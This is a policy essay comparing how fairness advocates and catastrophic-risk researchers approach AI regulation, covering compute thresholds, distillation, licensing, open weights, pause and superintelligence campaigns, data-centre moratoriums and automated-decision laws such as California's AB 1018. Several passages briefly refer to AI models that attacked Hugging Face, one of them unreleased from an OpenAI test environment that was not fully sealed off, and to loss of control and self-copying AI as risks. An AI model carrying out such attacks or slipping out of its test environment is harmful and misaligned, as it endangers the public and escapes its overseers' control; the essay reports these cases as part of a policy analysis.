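The California committee expected the 10^26 threshold to become outdated too, but it couldn't tell whether the figure would prove too high or too low. Better training data and designs might make a 10^25 model dangerous. Or 10^26 models might prove harmless, and testing them rigorously would make little sense once models of 10^28 or 10^29 existed. The committee therefore gave a new state body the power to change the compute figures from 2027. That body could not change the $100 million condition, so only the legislature could have adjusted it for a fall in the price of computation.

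Under SB 53, only the legislature can change which developers the law covers. An earlier version let the attorney general do so, but the Department of Technology will instead send legislators recommendations every year, starting by January 2027. Elected legislators have a better claim to make this decision, but they may be slow, and each attempt to change the law gives companies another chance to lobby for a weaker one.

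The Commission can move faster but has shown little sign of doing so. In July 2025, France and Germany reportedly wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The catastrophic-risk researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. By April 2026, experts expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, but the Commission had not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

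A company with one of these models may have a good chance of rebutting the presumption, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time rather than with a fixed level of ability. If a model near the frontier in 2025 could help someone make a weapon, an equally capable model might not be near the frontier two years later, even though it would be just as useful for making the weapon. The relative standard keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but catastrophic-risk researchers have reason to prefer a fixed standard for the most dangerous abilities.

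### The case for counting computation

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can apply them before the model exists. An earlier version of SB 1047 exempted models without hazardous capabilities, but developers had to claim the exemption before training. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, and a committee removed the exemption. However, a developer knows in advance roughly how much computation it will buy, so a law can use that amount to require it to secure the model during training. This would be impossible if the duty depended on a test result or the number of users.

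Computation is also fairly hard to dispute. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) called it an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but the best measure for legal certainty. It described benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, as too immature. By contrast, employers decide for themselves whether New York City's hiring law applies to them. A developer might also understate its computation, but it would have to hide the use of thousands of chips, often from the cloud company that bills it for them.

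SB 1047 would have made such checks easier by requiring operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model. Without such records, a regulator depends heavily on the developer's own count of the computation it used.

Thresholds also spare small companies and universities. In supporting SB 1047, Encode stressed that models above 10^26 FLOP would cost at least $100 million and that none yet existed publicly. The EU's AI Office first proposed 10^22 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model. The Commission raised this tenfold for similar reasons, after deciding that some of the examples behind it, from academic groups and research non-profits, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

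### Small systems that do serious harm

Fairness advocates object that training computation is a poor guide to what an organisation does with a system. The small screening model's training computation would still be 6 × 10^18 FLOP if an employer used it to reject a million applicants. SafeRent's tenant score did not account for housing vouchers, and a score calculated in a simple spreadsheet could have had the same flaw.

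Lowering the threshold would be a poor solution. A threshold low enough to include the screening model would also include enormous numbers of harmless programs, and a still simpler hiring formula could fall below it. The Commission's guidelines also show the opposite problem, because under them a model that only plays chess isn't general-purpose even if its developer trained it with 10^24 FLOP.

Counting users works better than measuring compute for identifying widely used models, but it can also miss discrimination. The EU's criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk include having at least 10,000 registered business users, but the pymetrics hiring software scored millions of applications for only 156 employers. A law could instead cover any software that makes or influences important decisions, such as whom to hire, regardless of how many companies use it.

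Representative Zoe Lofgren criticised SB 1047 for concentrating on hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Senator Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those problems. His answer was reasonable if those bills passed, but amendments had narrowed AB 2930, the bill on discrimination by automated decision tools, to employment. Fairness advocates therefore had little reason to assume that a separate law would cover housing or health care.

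### Efficiency, distillation and computation after training

Training computation has become a less reliable guide even to catastrophic risk. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in June 2025 that training methods were improving so fast that a threshold might need very frequent updates. If a new method cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by 90%, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model using 10^25 FLOP and have no duties in California.

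They were also concerned about distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter model to teach the 70-billion-parameter model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company doesn't have to count the 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP that went into the larger model. The student's own training takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it stays below the EU threshold even if it has learned some of the larger model's most dangerous skills.

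If the larger model writes private training text for the student, the company must also count the computation used to write it, including any text it later discards. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing 5 trillion tokens would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, raising the student's total to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the company published the text, it would not have to count that computation, and the student would fall below the threshold. The Commission exempts published synthetic text because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data, but publishing the text would not make the student any safer.

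Developers have also shifted computation from training to use. A model can often solve harder problems by working through more steps before answering. If the 70-billion-parameter model wrote a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, it would use roughly a thousand times as much computation, with no change in its training total. A training threshold therefore doesn't account for whether a customer asks for a quick answer or can pay for days of reasoning.

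Industry groups have used some of these objections to oppose the rules altogether. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* said that SB 1047's focus on computing power and cost was both too broad and too narrow, because cheaper and more efficient models could also cause critical harm. The criticism of the definition was fair, but the Chamber wanted legislators to reject the bill, not extend it to those models. In Europe, the software trade group BSA (2025) asked the Commission to replace "rigid compute-based thresholds" with a more flexible approach.

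Bommasani and colleagues drew the more limited conclusion that regulators should not rely on training computation alone, but could use it as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve closer scrutiny. A regulator could then examine a model's abilities and how people use it. This works well for models that exceed the threshold but turn out to be harmless. It misses dangerous models below the threshold unless the regulator has another way to include them, as the Commission does.

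### What the two groups told the authorities

Catastrophic-risk organisations have explicitly asked for compute thresholds, though the Future of Life Institute's 2024 proposals also included other triggers. A coalition including The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, told California legislators that SB 1047 set "clear standards" for models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train.

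Fairness advocates have been less direct. The clearest evidence is 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an April letter about the EU's code of practice. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, as well as The Future Society. A draft of the code had made it optional for providers to consider many risks to fundamental rights. The signatories wanted these on the main list of systemic risks, together with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent.

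The letter did not mention the compute threshold, but under its demands, a provider whose model passed 10^25 FLOP would have had to check whether the model could discriminate, as well as whether it could help with weapons. The signatories rejected the idea that only the companies building products on these models should deal with such risks. They also noted that the Act covers models that are less capable but have an equivalent impact.

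If the Commission had accepted their demand and then raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would no longer have had to look for discrimination unless the Commission designated the model. Fairness advocates may therefore have their own reason to oppose a higher threshold in Europe, even though 10^25 FLOP has no particular connection with bias.

The American evidence is more ambiguous. SEIU California and the Latino Community Foundation registered support for SB 1047, which included a compute threshold, and several fairness advocates later supported SB 53. Oakland Privacy wanted amendments to SB 1047, but the committee did not record which ones. EFF's request to refocus the bill on public computing was more an objection to its safety duties than to how it selected models.

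None of these fairness advocates is on record asking a legislature or the Commission to abolish compute thresholds. Their positions seem closer to an objection to using compute as the only trigger, though their silence is weak evidence because some may have had other priorities. Only the catastrophic-risk side is therefore on record supporting compute thresholds as a separate instrument, although organisations from both groups have backed bills that contain them.

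Adding a trigger based on use would give fairness advocates something they need without taking anything from catastrophic-risk researchers. The researchers would find it much harder to accept this trigger as a replacement for the compute threshold, because it could miss unreleased models. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so it had no customers to count and had made no decisions about jobs or housing.

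## Licences, pauses and open model weights

Legislators who set a compute threshold must still decide what developers of models above it may do. The American state laws on frontier models let developers build and release what they like, as long as they publish plans, report accidents and, in Illinois, hire auditors. Some catastrophic-risk researchers want governments to stop companies from training or releasing certain models. This demand led to a public quarrel with fairness advocates in 2023. By March 2026, organisations from both groups had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

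### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures.

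Further down was a list of things that developers and policymakers should work on in the meantime:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic, and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical safety research
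- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

A government could have adopted any of these measures without a pause. Fairness advocates had their own reasons to want several of them. In a brief the following month, for example, the AI Now Institute objected to developers' legal disclaimers.

The pause was much more divisive. The institute had cited a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and three of its authors criticised the letter. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, one of them, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, complained that nobody knew what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" and said that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people didn't have.

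The Future of Life Institute responded to both points in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above a certain amount of computation, and legislators later used the same measure. It also called discrimination and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act. This was a fair defence of the institute's record, but it didn't answer Mitchell's complaint about priorities, because the pause would have left every system already on the market in use, including any that discriminated.

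Both groups were divided over the pause letter. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who ran a laboratory on machine intelligence and normative theory, was among the first to sign it, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. But the AI safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, recalled that he had refused to sign a "deeply flawed letter" but had been glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because people have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI.

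### How a licence would work

A pause stops every developer for a time, whereas a licensing law stops each developer until it has satisfied a public authority. Licences could apply at two stages. A deployment licence would work like the approval of a medicine, with the developer submitting test results before it could sell the model. A development licence would be required before training. The United States already has a similar system for laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens, which must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. To get a development licence, an AI developer might have to show that thieves couldn't easily copy its model and that it would test for dangerous abilities partway through training.

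Catastrophic-risk researchers have good reason to want licences for both development and deployment, since a deployment licence alone would not cover an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face attack. An inspector with power over development could have asked why OpenAI had not fully sealed off its test environment, but might not have spotted the danger.

Licensing can also serve fairness advocates' aims. In October 2023, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* asked Congress for a tiered federal scheme like one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. It would have covered general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would have checked systems for bias and discrimination as well as loss of control and help with weapons of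 mass destruction. Before deploying an advanced system, a developer would have had to show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

One statute of this kind could give both groups much of what they want. But Encode is a bridging organisation, so the letter doesn't show that any organisation devoted mainly to fairness agreed. There is some support among scholars. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) quoted the abstract of a law article that recommended licences in many high-risk fields because AI had already harmed vulnerable people, who had few ways to seek redress. An article in Lawfare argued that government screening of models for present-day harms might also help regulators find dangerous systems before release.

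### Objections to licensing

Licensing may protect the largest companies from competition. Suppose an application costs $10 million. That would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but 25% to the cost of a $40 million one. A long wait for a decision would also hurt a new company more than an established one, because the new company may have no other product to sell.

The usual reply to concerns about competition is to license only the largest developers. The Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that its proposed pause concerned "a very small pool of actors", and a licensing law could use a compute threshold to limit its scope in the same way. This would spare universities and most start-ups, but a growing company would still need its first licence just as it began to compete with the leaders. On the other hand, a licensing authority could refuse a large company permission, which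 a disclosure law does not allow. The effect on competition would depend a good deal on whether the authority ever did so.

Limiting licences to the largest developers also makes them less useful to fairness advocates, since the vendors of small tenant-screening or hiring tools would not need one. The scheme that Encode and the Future of Life Institute proposed would avoid this by covering high-risk uses too. But an authority that can examine a handful of frontier models carefully might have to rush through thousands of hiring and housing tools. If it licensed a biased tool by mistake, the vendor could advertise the government licence.

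Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* raises a different difficulty: anyone can download free models that are good enough for many purposes. This is a weak objection to licensing the most dangerous systems when the best free models are far behind the frontier, but it becomes much stronger as the gap closes. If a free model can do in May what a licensed one could do in January, the licence has delayed unlicensed access to that capability by four months, unless the law also restricts publishing model weights.

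### The arguments over open weights

The case for such a restriction depends on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a toxin every year and one succeeds using textbooks and the internet. If three would succeed with a new open-weight model, its marginal risk is two successes a year. But if two could already succeed by tricking a closed chatbot into helping, the open model adds only one.

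Regulators who judge each release separately may overlook a gradual increase in danger. If five models in a row each add one success, the yearly total rises from one to six, even though no single release looks very dangerous. Regulators could avoid this by comparing every new model with the tools available in a fixed year. That would better measure how far the danger had grown, but would less accurately estimate the effect of blocking the latest model.

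Releasing weights is also close to irreversible. A company that finds a fault in a closed chatbot can repair it or switch it off. After Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta could not repair or switch off the copies. That March, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. They later took their model offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code to recreate it remained available on the internet.

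Fairness advocates also have reason to care about open model weights. In February 2019 the chip company NVIDIA published StyleGAN, which makes realistic pictures of human faces, and later that year people found its faces on fake social media accounts. NVIDIA could not take the model back from whoever made the accounts or from anyone who later wanted to use it for fraud or harassment.

Open weights also have advantages for both fairness advocates and catastrophic-risk researchers. A researcher who downloads a model can test it for racial bias or pathogen-related capabilities without asking the developer's permission or risking an account ban. Small companies and public bodies can build on the model without depending on its developer, which matters to fairness advocates who worry about corporate power. But open weights do not eliminate the concentration of that power. Brookings noted that Meta,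 one of the world's largest companies, had built its strategy around releasing LLaMA.

Some defenders of openness thought the whole case for frontier regulation was premature. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the licensing proposals of Anderljung and colleagues, recommended "openness, humility and broad consultation" while people learned more about the technology. Anderljung and colleagues themselves thought that open-source AI could be an important public good, but that developers should hold back models with potentially dangerous abilities until there was a safe way to release them.

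### The 2024 consultation and the evidence since

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration's consultation on open weights in early 2024 offers little basis for comparing the two groups, because few of the 326 respondents were non-profits. According to Aaronson and Moreno, the anonymous individuals who replied strongly favoured open-source AI, but their views are poor evidence of what either fairness advocates or catastrophic-risk researchers wanted. Catastrophic-risk organisations were also writing to other agencies. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to NIST request for information* recommended that the federal standards agency consider guidance for "open" models and minimum criteria for unacceptable risks.

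In July 2024 the administration advised against restricting the open-weight models then available, because it lacked enough evidence to justify doing so. It did not rule out restrictions on later models, and it wanted the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that officials in the United States, Australia and Colombia had not been responsive to public comments. The American decision was roughly what the anonymous respondents wanted, but officials could have reached it without reading their comments.

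By 2026 the evidence was more worrying. Perrigo estimated that the best open-weight models were three to six months behind those that attacked Hugging Face. If that is right, anyone might be able to download a model with similar hacking skills by about January 2027. The marginal risk of such a release could be large if criminals had no comparable tool. But defenders would get the model too, as the head of Hugging Face argued, and might use it to find and repair weaknesses first. Hospitals and small towns would probably be slower to do this than large companies, so a release that helped defenders on average could still endanger the public services that poorer people rely on.

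### The superintelligence statement

The 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence until it was safe and had strong public support. It was simpler than the pause letter, and it avoided two of that letter's weaknesses by not naming a particular model or setting a period of months. But it left governments to decide how to recognise a project to build superintelligence before the project succeeded.

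The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists losses of civil liberties and dignity alongside possible extinction. The signatories' reasons varied at least as much. Hardin (2026) quotes several of them in the institute's account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote about inequality and "our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". The computer scientist Stuart Russell mentioned extinction, and said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

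These people signed the same one-sentence statement, but they were worried about different things and did not quite agree on whether they were asking for a ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. That breadth is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence extends well beyond catastrophic-risk researchers, but weaker evidence that the signatories believe extinction is likely.

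The 2025 statement also divided people who worry about catastrophe. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* describes offering the 2025 statement to the head of every frontier AI company in the United States, none of whom signed it. Agreeing that AI could kill everyone had barely constrained the companies, but a prohibition would have applied to their own plans.

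Fairness advocates who doubt that superintelligence is possible could see a ban as harmless, or as publicity for the companies that promise to build it. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch criticised AI's leading proponents for treating superintelligence as inevitable. On that narrow point its view is compatible with the Future of Life Institute's, since a ban makes sense only if superintelligence can be prevented.

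### The call for red lines

In September 2025, a month before the superintelligence statement, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. More than 90 organisations signed, including the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI as well as the Center for Digital Democracy, an American consumer privacy group, and the Manushya Foundation, which works on human rights. Kate Crawford, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, signed as an individual. The signatories jointly endorsed the idea of limits without endorsing any particular limit.

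The organisers had deliberately left the limits open. Their examples included bans on social scoring and mass surveillance, which fairness advocates would welcome, and on AI that copies itself without permission, which catastrophic-risk researchers fear. Another example would directly affect open weights by prohibiting the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

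The organisers then held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six risks came up at every one: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Social scoring, mass surveillance and discrimination were not among them. The workshop participants were not the same people as the signatories, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But a fairness advocate who signed because the call mentioned "systematic human rights violations" might get a treaty with little on the violations she had in mind.

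### The 2026 declaration

The clearest joint endorsement came in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence. Public Citizen, Common Cause, TechEquity and the American Federation of Teachers signed it, as did the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI and Evitable. Consumer and labour organisations thus formally backed a pause-like demand that had mostly come from catastrophic-risk researchers.

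The signatories also endorsed something close to licensing. They wanted "pre-development review" of highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control, by overseers with real authority to prohibit them. They also wanted chatbots tested before release, as medicines are, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Before development and before release are the two stages at which a licence could apply, but the signatories did not say which authority would decide or how much computation would bring a system under the rules.

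The prohibition was one of 33 principles, which also dealt with monopolies, liability, privacy, addiction and children. A union might have signed mainly for the principle that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly" and accepted the one on superintelligence for the sake of an alliance. The Project Liberty Institute noted beside its signature that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. No other organisation on the list attached a reservation, but the others may not have agreed with every principle.

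None of the principles mentions discrimination or bias, and the Leadership Conference is not on the list of organisations. Hardin (2026) writes in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the declaration was meant to appeal to conservatives as well as progressives. Leaving out discrimination may have made it easier to win over religious and conservative groups, but it is the subject on which civil rights organisations have done the most work. The declaration is therefore strong evidence that catastrophic-risk researchers agree with the consumer and labour side of fairness advocacy, but much weaker evidence that they agree with civil rights groups.

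### Data-centre moratoriums

Another campaign to slow AI began with concerns about electricity bills and water. In December 2025, more than 230 groups asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres, in Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025). They warned that if the number of data centres tripled in five years, the centres would use as much electricity as about 30 million households. They also blamed data centres for most of a 21.3% rise in electricity rates between 2021 and 2024. That claim needs some caution because fuel prices also pushed up rates in those years.

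By June 2026 more than 520 groups backed the moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Myaisha Hayes of MediaJustice said developers disproportionately targeted low-income, rural and non-white communities for large projects. This fairness argument concerns where data centres are built rather than what models produce, so it would apply even to an unbiased hiring tool.

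The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* also recommends a temporary national halt. It praises a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop new construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. No organisation devoted mainly to catastrophic risk signed the December letter. Few of the letter's signatories also signed the 2026 declaration, though Progressive Democrats of America signed both.

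The conditions for ending each restriction show how far the aims differ:

| Call | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025, and declaration, 2026 | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
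| Red lines, 2025 | Uses and behaviours that governments have yet to choose | Never |
| Data-centre letter, 2025 | Approval and construction of new data centres | When regulations protect communities, families, health and the environment |

A company might satisfy much of the last condition by running its data centres on clean power, using little water and paying for its own grid connections, while still building superintelligence. A halt to construction would also do little to stop frontier training in the short run. An existing cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, running at half its peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations, California's compute threshold, in about 23 days, which is fast enough to train roughly 15 models of that size a year. A longer moratorium would matter more, because developers who wanted to train much larger models would eventually run out of data-centre capacity or move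 abroad.

Local opposition has so far been more effective than the letters to Congress. At least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count reported by Fortune (2026). Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict data centres. Towns that reject data centres over their water supply are not taking a position on superintelligence, though catastrophic-risk researchers may welcome any resulting delay.

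## Rules on automated decisions and discrimination

Some consumer and labour groups have backed a ban on superintelligence, but fairness advocates' central demand is a law on consequential decisions, such as who gets a job, a flat or a loan. In 2025, 57 organisations registered support for such a bill in California, but none of them works mainly on catastrophic risk.

### How a law on consequential decisions works

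Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced that bill, AB 1018, in February 2025. Its early versions contained most of what fairness advocates wanted. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the version of 3 July, which covered software that made or helped to make decisions in 16 areas, including employment, housing, health care and criminal sentencing. If a landlord used such software to screen tenants, the bill would have worked like this:

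1. Assessment: before selling the software, and every year afterwards, the developer would evaluate its accuracy and whether it was likely to affect protected groups differently. An independent auditor would check that the developer had complied.
2. Notice: before deciding, the landlord would tell each applicant in writing that it used the software and which personal attributes the software considered. Applicants could usually opt out.
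3. Explanation: within five days of the decision, the landlord would describe the software's output and how it had used it.
4. Correction and appeal: an applicant whose file included somebody else's eviction could have the mistake corrected and challenge the decision.
5. Enforcement: public authorities, including the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department, could seek up to $25,000 per violation. The bill gave applicants no right to sue.

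Only the assessment compares groups of people. The other steps help individuals.

It was unclear which software the bill covered. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025), the State Water Board feared that the definition could include Excel workbooks. California's prison department said it used no platforms it considered automated decision systems, but its list of risk assessment tools included COMPAS, the software that ProPublica had investigated for racial bias. Legislative staff thought compliance could cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Yet the state's technology department had concluded in May 2025 that no agency used high-risk automated systems, CalMatters reported. Both can be right only if the bill's definition was far broader than the department's.

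### AB 2930 and AB 1018

Bauer-Kahan's previous bill, AB 2930, was stricter in one respect. If a company's impact assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the June 2024 version barred the company from using or selling the tool until it had reduced the risk, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). Anderljung and colleagues had proposed much the same rule for frontier models, but AB 2930 left companies to assess their own tools.

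The committee listed twelve entries in support, including Consumer Reports, Equal Rights Advocates and the bridging organisation Economic Security California Action, but no catastrophic-risk organisation on either side. The 26 opponents were mostly businesses and trade associations, but they also included ACLU California Action and EFF. Civil liberties groups were therefore divided, but the reason is unclear because the committee summarised the industry's objections and not those of ACLU California Action and EFF. In August, legislators narrowed the bill to employment, then shelved it on the last day of the month. CalMatters' *AB 2930* records it as failed.

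AB 1018 passed the Assembly by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce then objected that the audits were costly and the right to opt out was unworkable. Bauer-Kahan agreed in July to remove the opt-out and the audits of deployers, and to delay audits of developers until 2030. In September, further amendments excluded most generative AI.

By then the bill had 57 entries in support and 85 in opposition. The supporters included unions, tenants' groups, EPIC and Public Citizen. The University of California, which supported SB 53, opposed AB 1018, and its health system expected the bill to cost it $42 million initially and about $24 million a year after that. Catastrophic-risk organisations were silent on the bill, and none was listed among its opponents.

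Bauer-Kahan paused the bill that month. In her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), Samantha Gordon of TechEquity described its protections as simple ones that would require companies to test their tools for bias and tell people when AI played a role in critical decisions. When the bill returned in August 2026, amendments had removed the bias-testing requirement.

| | Version of 3 July 2025 | Version of 28 August 2026 |
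|---|---|---|
| Areas covered | 16 | 7 |
| Assessment for bias | Yearly, by the developer | None |
| Independent audit | Developers, and deployers whose decisions affect more than 6,000 people in three years | None |
| Notice before a decision | Individual written disclosure | General notice, which may be on a website |
| Right to opt out | Yes, with exceptions | None |
| Explanation afterwards | Within 5 days | Within 30 days, if the outcome is adverse |
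| Appeal | Yes | Yes, if the outcome is adverse |

A landlord could have complied with the last version while using software that rejected Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones, as long as the landlord sent the required notices and heard appeals. Existing civil rights law would still have applied, but nobody would have had to produce the statistics needed to use it.

These concessions did not win over the bill's opponents. The Orange County Business Council, in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026), called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill because it created new compliance duties and a risk of lawsuits. The last entry in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*, from 30 August, the day before the session ended, shows the bill waiting for a Senate vote. It never got one, and the California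 Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as dead.

### The law that passed

Fairness advocates did win a narrower law, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored and Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The employer must then notify the worker and, on request, describe the data it used.

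EFF counted the law among the year's victories in Alajaji's *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026). But the law's rules on discipline and dismissal protect only people who already have a job, not rejected applicants. Human review is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds if reviewers have many cases to approve in little time and no reason to doubt the software.

SB 947 probably passed because unions wanted it. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for any presidential campaign, and that they won on seven of them. Few other fairness advocates can make such a threat, and a letter from an AI safety organisation would have added little to it.

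### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on automated decisions in May 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers had to carry out impact assessments, and people who received an adverse decision could appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. A deployer that discovered its system had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The frontier AI laws in California and New York impose no such duty, so Colorado's act came closer to the incident reporting that would help fairness advocates.

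Colorado's legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps notice, explanation, correction and human review but drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. California's legislators made a similar choice when they amended AB 1018 in August 2026. In both states, the duty to check for discrimination before anyone complained was harder to keep in the legislation than the duty to explain decisions afterwards.

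### Why predictive and generative systems need different rules

Impact assessments suit software built for one task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that developers train such systems on examples with known outcomes, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Developers can hold some examples back from training and compare the system's predictions for them with what happened. Another evaluator with the same data should get the same result. Evaluators can also calculate error rates for each racial group, because the system produces the same kind of output for everybody.

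A general-purpose language model has no single task of this kind. Its developer trains it largely to predict missing or upcoming words, and customers then use it to write children's stories, draft contracts or rank job applicants. A benchmark may show that the model tends to associate certain jobs with men, but this is weak evidence of how it will rank applicants for a specific vacancy under one employer's instructions. Wang and colleagues argue that rules aimed at the model as a whole are therefore likely to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They recommend regulating uses and impacts instead, and considering everything that contributes to a harm, including factors other than AI.

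Legislators have confused predictive and generative AI in both directions. Wang and colleagues cite a New York bill that defined AI in terms of predictions and decisions, even though its rules on stolen model weights were clearly meant for generative systems. A New Mexico bill required generative systems to disclose the "factors in the data" behind their outputs. It is reasonable to ask which factors produced a credit score, but nobody can give a useful answer for a model trained on much of the internet.

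AB 1018 shows how hard it is to define which AI systems a law should cover. The August 2026 text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), excluded a generative system that was "not intended or advertised" for profiling people to make consequential decisions. If an employer had pasted 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asked for the best ten, the chatbot's developer would probably have had no duties, which seems fair if it never offered the product for hiring. But depending on whose intention counted, the employer might have had none either, and applicants would then have lost their right to an explanation because their employer had chosen a less suitable tool.

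A rule based on how a model is used would close that gap, but it would not cover the unreleased models that worry catastrophic-risk researchers. Wang and colleagues' advice is therefore sound for hiring and housing but much less so for loss of control over AI.

### Discrimination in the EU code of practice

The European Union tried to deal with both kinds of harm at the level of the model, through the AI Act's rules on systemic risk and the voluntary code of practice that goes with them. Independent experts wrote the code in several drafts, and large-scale discrimination had a different place in the later ones:

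| Draft | Status of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First and second, November and December 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks |
| Third, March 2025 | On a second list, which providers could choose to consider |
| Final, July 2025 | Not on the main list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks |

Every signatory has to assess the four risks on the final main list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory has to assess discrimination in the same depth only if it first concludes that its model could cause discrimination that amounts to a systemic risk.

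Both sides could appeal to the Act's definition. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This favours the shorter list, since a simple scoring formula can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. But the definition also includes negative effects on fundamental rights that can spread at scale. A language model that steered Black homebuyers towards poorer areas might do so through hundreds of property websites at once, and none of them could retrain it. Reading the definition to cover discrimination seems at least as natural, though a provider can't test for bias in uses it doesn't know about.

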